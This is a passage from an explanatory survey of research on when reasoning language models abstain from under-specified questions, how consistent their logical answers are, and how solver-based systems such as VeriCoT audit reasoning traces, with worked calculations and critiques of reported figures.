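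### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model that answers "$8" to the payphone question may have missed that a premise was absent, or it may have noticed and answered anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two failures in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. They first found that several leading models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of under-specified questions, although the same models correctly answered most of the questions that were complete.

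They then studied two open reasoning models more closely. They used a language model to judge whether each response indicated that something was missing and whether the final answer was an abstention. Human annotators agreed with its judgments about 96% of the time on both questions.

The group compared the untouched models with three alternatives. The first was a prompt telling the model to check for missing information before it started. The second was plain reinforcement learning, which gave the model a point for abstaining on an incomplete question or answering a complete one correctly, and took a point away for abstaining on a complete one. The third was the group's own method, judge-then-solve.

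| Model | Setting | Detected the gap | Abstained | Share of detections acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Untouched | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41% |
| | Prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93% |
| | Plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81% |
| | Judge-then-solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | almost 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Untouched | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40% |
| | Prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90% |
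| | Plain reinforcement learning | 77.8% | 63.6% | 82% |
| | Judge-then-solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99% |

The last column is the abstention rate divided by the detection rate. After plain reinforcement learning, this is 52.7 ÷ 64.7, or about 81%, for the DeepSeek model and 63.6 ÷ 77.8, or about 82%, for Qwen3. The Qwen3 figure is uncertain because Gu and colleagues report a detection rate of 77.8% in their text and 69.4% in their tables. The lower rate would mean that Qwen3 abstained in 92% of the cases it detected.

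Gu and colleagues call the difference between the two rates the detection-to-abstention gap. It was very large in the untouched models, which abstained on only two in five of the questions where they detected a missing premise. But the gap accounts for less than half of the failures. Out of every 100 incomplete questions, the untouched DeepSeek model answered about 27 after noticing the missing premise and about 55 without any sign of having noticed it. After plain reinforcement learning, the numbers fell to 12 and 35.

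The prompt worked about as well as plain reinforcement learning, though it required no training and gave the models no new information about any question. This is a first hint that the models were already capable of doing better.

### Judge-then-solve training

Judge-then-solve makes the model decide whether a question has an answer before it tries to solve it. The model lists the known facts, checks whether they are enough, and then writes a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable". In one example, the question is how many slices of a pizza are left after Jenny gives a third of it to Bill and a quarter to Mark, and eats two slices herself. The problem doesn't state how many slices the whole pizza had. With 12 slices there would be 3 left, and with 24 there would be 8, so the model must write "unanswerable", stop reasoning and abstain.

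Gu and colleagues first trained the models on 1,091 examples of this format. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that adds up four parts:

- 1 point for following the format.
- 1 point if the final response matches the verdict, so that the model abstains after "unanswerable" and answers after "answerable".
- The same task points as in plain reinforcement learning, provided that the response has earned both of the points above.
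- Up to 0.1 points either way for length. If the model wrongly answers an incomplete question, shorter responses lose less. If it fails on a complete one, longer responses do.

Under the task's scoring, a model should abstain only if it estimates that a premise is more likely to be missing than not. Let p be its estimate of the probability that a premise is missing, and q its estimate of the probability that it would answer correctly if none were. Abstaining earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, and answering earns (1 − p)q. If the model is certain it would answer correctly (q = 1), it should abstain only if p is above 2/3. If it is certain it would answer incorrectly (q = 0), it should abstain if p is above 1/2.

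The format requires the model to abstain once it has written "unanswerable", so the near-perfect figures in the last column of the table mostly show that the model followed the format. The abstention rate is the better measure. It rose to 88.5% for the DeepSeek model, a large improvement over everything else the group tried. For Qwen3 it rose to only 72.4%, the detection rate was no higher than with the prompt, and more than a quarter of the gaps still went unnoticed.

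The training also lowered accuracy on complete questions, from 91.8% to 86.8% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen3, mainly because both now refused some questions they should have answered. Whether this is acceptable depends on the use. A doctor would probably accept a few needless refusals to avoid advice based on an invented test result, while a student with a homework problem might not. Gu and colleagues trained each model only once per method, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

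### What reasoning training does to abstention

Reasoning models did worse than instruction-tuned models on AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models recognize questions they can't answer, including those with a missing premise. They did worse even though they spend longer on each question; instruction-tuned models have learned to follow requests but not to write a long trace first. The benchmark combines 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some questions leave out context, and others rest on a false premise, need up-to-date information or ask about things nobody knows. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 24% drop in AbstentionBench's abstention measure after fine-tuning.

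Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, which compared reasoning models from six families with their instruction-tuned counterparts. They took the questions from AbstentionBench and from QuestBench, a set of school maths problems with one variable removed. In every prompt, they warned the model that information might be missing and told it to abstain if so. The reasoning models were all better at answering complete questions than at abstaining on incomplete ones. Overall, the instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining than the reasoning models, although this difference came mainly from four of the six pairs.

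Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning training. This is probably partly right, but their main statistic is the gap between accuracy on the two kinds of question. Training that only improved a model's maths would widen that gap even if the model abstained as often as before. The paired models can also differ in other ways. In one pair, the reasoning model came from DeepSeek and its counterpart from Meta.

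They also asked people to judge 24 of the questions. The 83 participants who passed an attention check identified incomplete questions at a rate well above chance, and spent about as long on them as on complete ones. Every reasoning model abstained less accurately than the participants. However, the comparison favors the participants, because they saw examples of both types and had to choose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable" before doing anything else, much like the first step of judge-then-solve.

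The models' traces were at least as long on incomplete questions as on complete ones, even though the first mention of missing information came within roughly the first quarter. Some then estimated the missing number and carried on, for instance by settling on a common number of students for a campus. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small models to stop sooner, with the reward

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

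Accuracy is 1 or 0, n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first sentence that identifies the missing information. If a model identifies the missing information in sentence 10 of 40 and then abstains at the end, its reward is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 × 30/40 = 0.625. If it stops after sentence 12, its reward is about 0.92. The trained models wrote traces 44% shorter on average and abstained more often, but their accuracy on complete questions fell by about three points. A reward for accuracy alone also improved abstention, so a model doesn't have to stop early to abstain.

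Tong and colleagues trained models themselves, which gives more control than comparing finished ones. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers to complete problems. On their benchmark, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 22.8 to 8.7 and Qwen3-14B's from 29.2 to 5.3, but Llama-3.1-8B's rose slightly, from 3.3 to 6.2. The Qwen models had first gone through supervised training on the group's synthetic data, and the Llama model had not, so the reinforcement learning may have erased something the Qwen models had just learned.

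The same models behaved very differently when Tong and colleagues added a line to the prompt telling them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. With this line, Qwen3-8B abstained on 72.6% of questions in UMWP, a set of unanswerable maths problems, before the answer-only training and 74.1% after it. The training had apparently made the model less likely to raise the issue without removing its ability to do so. The evidence would be stronger if the group had also reported how often the line made the model refuse answerable questions.

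They trained other versions to abstain, or to follow the order of preference in the table of responses. Training to abstain gave Qwen3-8B a score of 48.7, close to what it would get by abstaining every time. Training on the full order of preference raised this only to 51.7. Abstention appeared early in that training, while asking questions and giving conditional answers developed more slowly. In a shorter run, raising the proportion of incomplete problems from 10% to 50% increased the benchmark score from 28.3 to 53.2 but reduced accuracy on ordinary school maths from 92.5% to 82.1%.

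### A reminder and a single example

Li and Gu, who also worked on the judge-then-solve study, tested how small an intervention could change a model's behaviour. They used a two-sentence reminder to answer if the information is sufficient and abstain if it is not. They then tried to make its effect permanent by training on the payphone question alone.

The training uses two copies of the same model. One copy sees the incomplete question without the reminder and writes an answer. A frozen copy sees the question with the reminder. At each token of the first copy's answer, the training compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token:

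difference = sum, over all tokens, of p × ln(p/q)

Here p is the probability without the reminder and q the probability with it. Suppose the model can either continue the calculation or stop. If the copy without the reminder gives these options probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the copy with the reminder gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the difference is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. It would be zero if the two copies gave the same probabilities. Training adjusts the copy without the reminder to reduce the average difference. It ran for only ten updates, with 32 attempts at the question in each, and nobody told the model the right answer or even that the question was incomplete.

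The test had 404 unanswerable and 340 answerable questions in maths, history and science.

| Model | Setting | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Untouched | 53.5% | 84.7% |
| | Reminder | 69.6% | 82.6% |
| | One training example | 64.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Untouched | 47.0% | 90.6% |
| | Reminder | 74.8% | 90.3% |
| | One training example | 86.1% | 87.1% |
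| Qwen3-8B | Untouched | 47.8% | 92.1% |
| | Reminder | 78.7% | 90.0% |
| | One training example | 85.9% | 89.1% |

For the two larger models, a single example worked better than either the reminder it came from or one pass through 1,120 training questions. Many of those questions had no missing premise, and on these the two copies hardly differ.

The increase in abstention seems to depend on the missing premise. When Li and Gu restored the deleted sentence and trained Qwen3-4B on the complete payphone question, it abstained no more than before. Training on vague questions with no maths, such as one about which unnamed cause produced an unnamed outcome, raised abstention to 76.7% on average. Training on the triangle and coin problems had almost no effect. Li and Gu suggest that these were too intricate for even the reminded copy to call unanswerable, but a simpler explanation is that both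 have answers. However, training on an ordinary complete problem about picking apples also raised abstention, from 47.0% to 60.9%, which doesn't fit this pattern as neatly.

Li and Gu also had a judge check, from the traces alone, whether Qwen3-4B had identified the gap before it answered. The judge found that the original model explicitly identified the gap in 316 of the 404 unanswerable questions but still answered 135 of those 316 (42.7%). After training, the model identified the gap in 356 questions and answered 16 of those (4.5%).

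A simple classifier could tell answerable from unanswerable questions using the model's internal activations. Given one question of each kind, it ranked them correctly about 96% of the time, both before and after training. The information was present from the start, though this doesn't prove that the model used it. The classifier may also have detected side effects of deleting a sentence, which makes a question shorter and often a little odd.

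These results suggest that much of the failure comes from a habit of answering. Ten updates on one question cannot teach a model how to find missing premises in history and graduate-level science, so it must already have been able to find many of them, and answered anyway because its training had mostly rewarded answers. Ordinary tests encourage guessing in the same way.

It is less clear how much of the failure is habit. In Li and Gu's data, the untouched model identified the gap in about 63% of the cases where it failed to abstain. In the earlier study by Gu and colleagues, the share was 33% for the DeepSeek model and 40% for Qwen3. The models, questions and judging instructions all differed, and any of these could explain the discrepancy.

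Models may fail to notice a missing premise partly out of habit. The prompt in the earlier study raised Qwen3's detection rate from 52.9% to 72.8%, so that model could find many gaps it normally missed. But even the best-trained models in the two studies missed more than a tenth of the gaps, apart from any mislabelled questions, and this may well be due to a lack of ability. Li and Gu tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters from a single family, and much larger models may fail for different reasons.

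### When "Unknown" is one of the options

If a reminder can make a model abstain correctly, the wording of a prompt might also make it abstain when the premises settle the answer. Ling and colleagues tested this with logic problems whose premises always entail or contradict the claim. Half came from FOLIO, which people wrote, and half from FLD, which a program generated. Three models first chose between "True" and "False", then did the same problems with "Unknown" as a third option.

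The models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the problems, although it was never correct, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. When the third option was "Triangular" or "Cerulean" instead, the models chose it almost as often. One response read, "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty."

Ling and colleagues conclude that the "Unknown" option itself triggers the abstention, and that the models often abstain on problems they can solve. The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because accuracy would also fall if the models answered "Unknown" only when they would otherwise have guessed. With two options, a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest gets half its guesses right, so its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. If it answered "Unknown" instead of guessing, its accuracy would fall to k, which equals 2 × the original accuracy −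 1.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy with True and False only | Expected accuracy without guesses | Accuracy with "Unknown" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 56.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.8% | 23.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 53.0% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 74.0% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 68.4% | 72.0% |
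| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 76.0% | 79.2% |

The last two columns are close in every row. Most of the lost accuracy could have come from lucky guesses that the models stopped making. This calculation assumes every wrong answer was a guess, so it would underestimate how many questions a model can answer without guessing if the model makes consistent mistakes.

Ling and colleagues have better evidence that some of the abstentions were needless. They removed the "Unknown" option and asked again about the problems on which the models had abstained, and 66.1% of the answers were right. By the same formula, the models could solve about 32% of these problems, so perhaps a third of the abstentions were needless and the rest look like real uncertainty. The share varied a lot, and GPT-5.4-nano did no better than chance on the FLD problems on which it had abstained. The models were also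 far from choosing "Unknown" at random, since they chose it on 85.1% of the problems where it was the correct answer.

An uncertain model's behavior still depends on the answer format. On LogiQA, a set of four-option logic questions, GPT-5.4-nano answered only half of the questions correctly. With "Unknown" added as a fifth option, the model chose it just 5.6% of the time and otherwise kept guessing, compared with 69.4% on FLD. Relabelling the answers to the True/False problems as A, B and C changed little, so the letters don't explain the difference. A likelier reason is that "Unknown" is a natural verdict on a logical claim, whereas people expect a multiple-choice question to list the right answer.

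An abstention rate therefore means little without the rate of needless abstention under the same prompt. Li and Gu report both, which makes their result more convincing than a high abstention score alone. In the Gemma 4 family, instruction tuning increased needless abstention in the two smallest models but had little effect on it in the two largest. The strongest models may be less sensitive to the option to abstain, but the three commercial models Ling and colleagues tested were all small, inexpensive versions.

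## Tests of whether a model's own answers agree

A model's answers to related questions can expose an error even if nobody knows the right answers, because logic limits which answers can be right together. Under the negation rule, if a claim is True, its negation is False, and if one is Unknown, so is the other. Suppose a model answers True to "Eli is an employee" and Unknown to "Eli is not an employee". We can tell without a solver that at least one of these answers is wrong.

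Each question has three possible answers, so a pair of questions has nine possible pairs of answers. Only three obey the rule: True and False, False and True, and Unknown and Unknown. A model that answers True to "Eli is an employee" and False to "Eli is not an employee" passes the test, although both answers are wrong. Asking more questions may not expose the error. The model could also answer False to "Eli is a contractor" and remain consistent, because its answers describe an office that fits all five premises. Its mistake is to treat that office as the only one the premises allow. Checking for agreement can therefore prove that a model has made an error but can't rule one out.

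Similar rules exist for "and" and "or". In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025) gave models facts from a database and asked whether statements were correct. Under their rules, a model should accept "p and q" exactly when it accepts both parts, and "p or q" exactly when it accepts at least one. Llama2-7B accepted the combined statement that Brazil has artistic gymnastics and that the 2012 Olympics included it, but rejected the part about Brazil on its own.

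The "or" rule works there because every statement is either true or false, but it fails for the three verdicts. The office premises entail that Eli is an employee or a contractor, but they do not entail either one alone. A checker that applied the rule to entailment would report an inconsistency in a correct set of answers.

### Asking about a claim and its negation

FOLIO is a set of short stories with conclusions labelled True, False or Unknown, with both premises and conclusions translated into first-order logic. It is a popular test of three-way reasoning, although some of its labels are wrong. *Coherence Under Commitment* (Mohammad and Hasan, 2026) gives an example with three premises: John regularly drinks coffee, everyone who regularly drinks coffee depends on caffeine, and everyone who depends on caffeine gets a headache when they go without coffee. The conclusion that John will get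 a headache without coffee is True.

Huang and colleagues tested the negation rule on 204 FOLIO examples. When they asked about each claim only once, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often answered Unknown to decidable claims (those whose correct label is True or False). They then used the rule to revise the answers:

1. Ask about the claim and, separately, about its negation. If one answer is True and the other False, accept them.
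2. If either answer is Unknown, ask that question again, with an instruction to keep Unknown only if a specific fact is missing and to name that fact.
3. If one answer is now definite and the other is still Unknown, go by the definite one. For example, True for "Eli is not an employee" becomes False for "Eli is an employee".
4. If both answers are still Unknown, ask for a yes or no on whether the claim follows, and the same for its negation. One yes and one no settle the verdict. Otherwise, it stays Unknown.
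5. If both answers are definite but clash, ask the model to choose between the two consistent verdicts.

This took between four and five calls per claim on average. The last row of the table follows from the percentages Huang and colleagues report.

| | GPT-5.2, asked once | GPT-5.2, full procedure | Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked once | Claude Sonnet 4.5, full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.7% | 68.1% | 42.2% | 49.0% |
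| Decidable claims marked Unknown | 41.5% | 36.3% | 72.6% | 53.3% |
| Definite answers to the 69 undetermined claims | 8 | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| All wrong definite answers | 18 | 16 | 20 | 32 |

Accuracy rose for both models, but accuracy counts a missed conclusion and a hallucinated one as equal errors. If the main goal is to avoid hallucinated inferences, the procedure helped GPT-5.2 slightly and made Claude considerably worse. The step that goes by the definite answer may be responsible, because when a claim is undetermined, it lets one wrong definite answer override a correct Unknown. Huang and colleagues don't report which step changed each answer, so this is only a guess.

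Some of the improvement may come from asking the model again. In both of Huang and colleagues' worked cases, GPT-5.2 gave a definite answer when they asked about the claim once, but answered Unknown to the same claim during the procedure. They did not compare their method with asking the same question several times and taking a vote. Extra calls don't guarantee an improvement, though, since an earlier version with three calls per claim left GPT-5.2's accuracy on the training examples unchanged.

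The test was also narrow. The models read formulas, not English stories, and had to answer with a single label and no reasoning trace. With formulas, Huang and colleagues could negate a claim by putting "NOT:" in front of it, which avoids mistakes in negating English sentences. A model that always answered Unknown would have scored 33.8%, not far below Claude's 42.2%.

### Consistency without commitment

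A model that answers Unknown to everything never breaks the negation rule. Mohammad and Hasan propose a score that exposes such models. They ask whether the premises entail the claim and, separately, whether they entail its negation. Each time, they measure how much probability the model gives to "yes" as opposed to "no":

commitment = P(yes, the claim follows) + P(yes, its negation follows)

violation = commitment − 1, or 0 if commitment is below 1

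If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, commitment is 1.7 and the violation is 0.7, because the model assigns high probability to both sides. If they are 0.9 and 0.05, commitment is 0.95 and there is no violation, with high probability on only one side. If both are 0.05, there is again no violation, but commitment is only 0.1.

Mohammad and Hasan tried this on 204 FOLIO examples using small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-3B had the lowest average violation, 0.025, but its average commitment was 0.115 and it reached a definite verdict on only 7.4% of the claims. TinyLlama-1.1B had an average commitment of 1.698 and contradicted itself to some degree on every example. A ranking by consistency alone would put Qwen2.5-3B first, mainly because it rarely reaches a definite verdict.

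But commitment should be close to 0 when a claim is undetermined, because the right answer to both questions is then "no". By Mohammad and Hasan's count, 62 of the 204 claims are undetermined, so a perfect reasoner would average about 0.70, not the 1 they treat as ideal. Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 0.674, close to the perfect reasoner's score, but got only 40% of the verdicts right.

The commitment score is more useful when split by the correct label. A perfect reasoner would score 1 on true and false claims and 0 on undetermined ones. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 0.13 on true claims and 0.09 on both false and undetermined claims, while TinyLlama averaged 1.70 on all three. Neither model's commitment depended much on whether the premises settled the question.

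### Rewordings and sets of questions

Another way to test agreement is to ask the same question in different words. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of five related questions. Some rewordings use the contrapositive, which swaps the two halves of a conditional and negates both. For example, "every auditor is an employee" becomes the equivalent statement "anyone who is not an employee is not an auditor".

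GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the base questions right but was consistent across all versions of a question in only 60.3% of cases. It scored 72.4% on contrapositives and 84.6% on double negatives, while superficial rewording made little difference. Since it answered nearly all the base questions correctly, most of these inconsistencies must come from wrong answers to the reworded versions, which a test using only the base wording would have missed.

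Reasoning improves consistency, though not uniformly. The reasoning model o4-mini was consistent on 96.9% of families, and a higher effort setting raised GPT-5.4-mini to 85.4%. The same change left the larger GPT-5.4's overall consistency unchanged, because it did better on nested negations but worse on questions with words such as "all" and "some".

Researchers have also tested whether a model's answers to different but related questions agree. A survey, *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), gives the example of Macaw, an older question-answering model that answered yes to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?" but no to "Does a magpie have wings?" *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* describes a larger test, where seven models accepted premises in separate queries but denied what followed from them 17% to 58% of the time. Reasoning traces reduced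 these failures but didn't eliminate them.

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* covers 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The most consistent, GPT-4.1, answered 83.0% of individual questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of the question sets. Independent errors on individual questions could explain most of this gap, without a separate failing in consistency. The sets have just under four questions on average, so at 83% accuracy, independent errors would leave only about 49% of sets free of mistakes.

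Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, used a solver to check whether a model's answers could all be true together with the premises. They wrote 390 scenarios on topics such as scheduling and access control, each with a set of about five questions. Without a reasoning trace, five models got 74% to 80% of the answers right, but only 46% to 56% of the sets of answers were consistent. When answers conflicted, the solver identified which ones, and the model tried to revise them.

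For DeepSeek-R1, this raised the share of consistent sets from 56% to 94%, while accuracy rose only from 80% to 85%. Consistency was therefore nearly perfect while about one answer in seven was still wrong. (Elsewhere, Salla and colleagues report 68% accuracy and 62% consistency for the same model before any repair, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.)

Their check also misses many hallucinated inferences by design. It treats an answer of "entailed" as a commitment that the claim is true, and "unknown" as no commitment. A model that wrongly judged "Eli is an employee" to be entailed would pass, because the premises allow Eli to be an employee. The check catches a claim that the premises contradict, but it catches one they leave undetermined only if the claim conflicts with another of the model's answers.

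### Listing every consistent combination

*LogiConBench* (2026) tests consistency directly. A program builds a network of statements linked by logical relations, picks two to five that lie close together, and works out which combinations of true and false they can have. It then turns the formulas into English with randomly chosen words. The full collection has 280,000 examples.

Suppose the three statements are "Eli is an auditor and works nights", "Eli is an auditor" and "Eli is an auditor or a contractor". There are eight ways to label them true or false. If the first is true, so is the second, and if the second is true, so is the third. That leaves four possible labelings: all true, only the first false, only the third true, and all false.

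In one task, models had to decide whether a single combination was contradictory. GPT-5, given worked examples that included the reasoning, was right about 93% of the time with two statements and 90% with five. In a harder task, models had to list every consistent combination. GPT-5 got the complete list right for 41% of the two-statement problems, 51% with three, 30% with four and 16% with five, averaging 34%. Most other models almost never got a whole list right. In a third task, models had to write new, mutually consistent statements, and the best result fell from 84% for two groups of statements to 43% for five.

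When every item must be right, even a low error rate causes many failures. Five statements have 32 combinations, and a model that judged each combination correctly 95% of the time, independently, would complete the list in only 19% of problems. But this doesn't explain the result for two statements, which have just four combinations. At 93% accuracy on each combination, GPT-5 should have completed about three quarters of the lists, but it completed only 41%. It may have trouble searching systematically even when there are few combinations to check.

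The answer key could also be wrong, because the program finds the possible combinations by following links between statements and can miss a connection. For example, "Eli is not an auditor and works nights" is linked to "Eli is an auditor or works nights" through "Eli is an auditor". If the first statement is true, Eli is not an auditor, but that alone leaves the second either true or false. The key would therefore allow the first to be true and the second false, which is impossible because Eli works nights if the first is true.

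It is unclear how often such errors occur, but they would produce a pattern like the one in GPT-5's results. As the number of statements increased from two to five, its accuracy rose from 94% to almost 100% on combinations marked contradictory and fell from 93% to 80% on those marked consistent. Some of the combinations marked consistent may really be contradictory. Rechecking every combination with a solver could settle this. None of the tested models is newer than 2025, so the 34% is a poor guide to what models can do now.

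### Reasoning with contradictory answers

If a model's answers contradict each other, an ordinary solver cannot usefully take them as premises, because in classical logic contradictory premises entail every statement. Logicians have developed paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction about one person does not entail every statement about another.

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, build a language model's judgements into such a logic. They ask the model to verify a basic statement and, separately, to refute it. There are four outcomes:

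- The model verifies the statement and cannot refute it.
- It refutes the statement and cannot verify it.
- It does both, which counts as a contradiction.
- It does neither, which counts as a gap in its knowledge.

The system stores each result, so the model cannot change its answer partway through a proof.

On factual questions from two benchmarks, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves on about 30% of the proposed answers, both verifying and refuting them. When Allen and colleagues kept only the clear verdicts, a combined accuracy measure (macro F1) rose from 0.633 to 0.699 on one benchmark and from 0.657 to 0.736 on the other. But this discarded about 41% of the questions, presumably including many of the hardest, while the comparison method had to answer every question.

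They also tested the system on 228 statements about medicines, some deliberately false. One false rule was that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, are not addictive. The reasoner derived 712 further statements, and GPT-4o's judgements conflicted with the collection in 92 places. For example, the rules implied that Valium is not addictive, which GPT-4o refuted. The system flagged the conflict and could still conclude that Valium is a sedative. A consistency check on the collection alone might have found nothing wrong, since false statements can be consistent with one another.

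Logics that tolerate contradictions in this way don't allow the step from "Eli is an employee or a contractor" and "Eli is not a contractor" to "Eli is an employee", because "Eli is a contractor" might be both true and false. They therefore lose some valid conclusions even when nothing is contradictory.

Allen and colleagues prove that their system keeps the logic's guarantees that it derives only what follows and can derive everything that follows. Both guarantees take the model's judgements as given. In the medicine example, those judgements come from what GPT-4o learned in training rather than from premises in the prompt. If the model confidently verifies a false statement and fails to refute it, the system treats that statement as true and derives valid conclusions from it.

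## Solver audits of reasoning, step by step

A step-by-step audit looks for the faulty step in a model's reasoning. A language model translates each step of the reasoning trace into logic, and a solver tests whether the step follows from the premises and the earlier steps. Comparing a model's answers can reveal that one of them is wrong, but not where the reasoning went wrong. An audit can also catch a trace that reaches the right answer by a bad argument.

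Auditing is difficult mainly because people and models leave many premises unstated when they reason in ordinary language. The auditor has to supply some of them or it will reject almost every trace, but supplying them too freely lets it justify almost anything.

### Auditing the claim about Charlie's benefits

Feng and colleagues explain their system, VeriCoT, with the trace about Charlie's benefit, which came up earlier. VeriCoT keeps a list of established statements, which is empty at the start, and takes each step of the trace through this procedure:

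1. A language model translates the step into a formula. If it still fails after several attempts, VeriCoT records the step as untranslatable.
2. The solver tests whether the established statements contradict the formula. If they do, the step is contradictory.
3. The solver tests whether the established statements entail the formula. If they do, the step is supported and joins the list.
4. If they do neither, a language model looks for premises that would make the step follow. It can take them from the question, the source document or common sense, and VeriCoT discards any that conflict with the list.
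5. As an option, a language model judges the new premises. It checks whether the document really contains those attributed to it, and whether the common-sense ones are acceptable.
6. If the list and the new premises together entail the step, it is supported. Otherwise it is ungrounded.

In the example, every step passes.

| Step in the trace | Premise that VeriCoT adds | Where the premise comes from |
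|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | The same statement | The question |
| Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023. | A person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. | Common sense |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. | A child who is under 21 and lives with a parent qualifies. | The document |
| Charlie qualifies in 2023. | None | |

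The third step doesn't match the document's rule but follows from it, because anyone who is 18 or younger is also under 21. This premise about age is a bridging assumption. VeriCoT writes out such assumptions, so readers can see what they would have to accept to accept the argument.

Now suppose the second step is that Charlie is at most 15. As explained earlier, the premise about age neither proves nor refutes this claim, although Feng and colleagues call the claim a contradiction. Their own procedure would record the step as ungrounded, because Charlie's birth year and living situation, the only items on the list at that point, don't settle the claim, and adding the premise about age doesn't prove it.

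Because the test for contradiction comes before the search, it would miss any premise the search turned up that made Charlie older than 15. The label "ungrounded" can therefore cover false steps.

VeriCoT's published pseudocode adds ungrounded steps to the list of established statements too. The final step, that Charlie qualifies, would then pass, and could rely on the false claim about his age. VeriCoT would still reject the whole trace because one step failed, but it would not flag later steps that depend on the failed one.

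### What a pass is worth

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on 400 ProofWriter puzzles, 340 biomedical questions with research abstracts (BioASQ), and 367 questions on US tax law (SARA). A trace passed only if every step passed. The accuracy for failing traces can be calculated from the other figures.

| Question set | Traces that passed | Correct answers, passing traces | Correct answers, failing traces | Correct answers overall |
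|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% | 80.0% |

The paper describes a pass as a strong predictor of a correct answer. This is true for ProofWriter, but the evidence from BioASQ and SARA is weak. Only about 86 BioASQ traces passed, so the difference of four percentage points could easily be due to chance. About 56 SARA traces passed, and the eight-point difference there is suggestive at best. A failed trace was even less informative about the answer on these two sets. Roughly five in six of the correct answers to SARA's tax questions came with a trace that failed.

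The ProofWriter sample also left out every puzzle whose answer is Unknown, so it can't show how well VeriCoT catches a model that gives a definite answer to an undetermined question. Some of the puzzles use the closed-world reading, which treats any unprovable claim as false. A solver can't derive that the claim is false from the stated premises alone, so some of the failing traces may have been correct.

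Most passes depended on the premises that VeriCoT added. When Feng and colleagues turned off the search for premises, the pass rates fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. The models' answers were equally accurate in both conditions, so VeriCoT was probably checking the same traces. If so, the drop came entirely from turning off the search.

The quality of the added premises therefore matters a great deal. The judge accepted 87% to 96% of the premises attributed to the source text, depending on the question set, and 84% to 93% of the common-sense ones. But the judge is also a language model, so it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the premises.

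A premise can also repeat the step it is meant to support. In one tax example, the step is that a section of the tax code covers all agricultural labour, and the "common-sense" premise is the same claim. This did no harm because, according to the prompt, the section applies to agricultural labour. But if the search can add the step itself as a premise, it can support any step that doesn't contradict the list, and only the optional judge can prevent this.

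### Three failures with correct answers

Feng and colleagues print one trace for each kind of failure, and all three reached the correct answer.

The ungrounded step comes from a ProofWriter puzzle about animals. The trace contains the statement that the mouse eats the tiger, followed by a remark that there are no other eating relationships. VeriCoT found nothing to support this remark. In the puzzle, the rabbit also eats the dog, which contradicts the remark as VeriCoT translated it, assuming the animals are all different. VeriCoT missed the contradiction because it collects premises only as it needs them. The rest of the argument didn't depend on the remark.

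The contradictory step concerned whether connexin hemichannels, a type of pore in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. It stated that large therapeutic molecules can pass through them. The source text puts the limit at 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), and VeriCoT added the premise that these molecules are heavier. But the text also describes channels made of one connexin, Cx43, as permeable to macromolecules, so the conflict seems to come at least partly from the source rather than from the model's reasoning.

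The untranslatable step was a caveat in a tax-law trace that "there might be jurisdictional implications". The caveat was sensible but wasn't an inference, and VeriCoT's formal language can't express "might".

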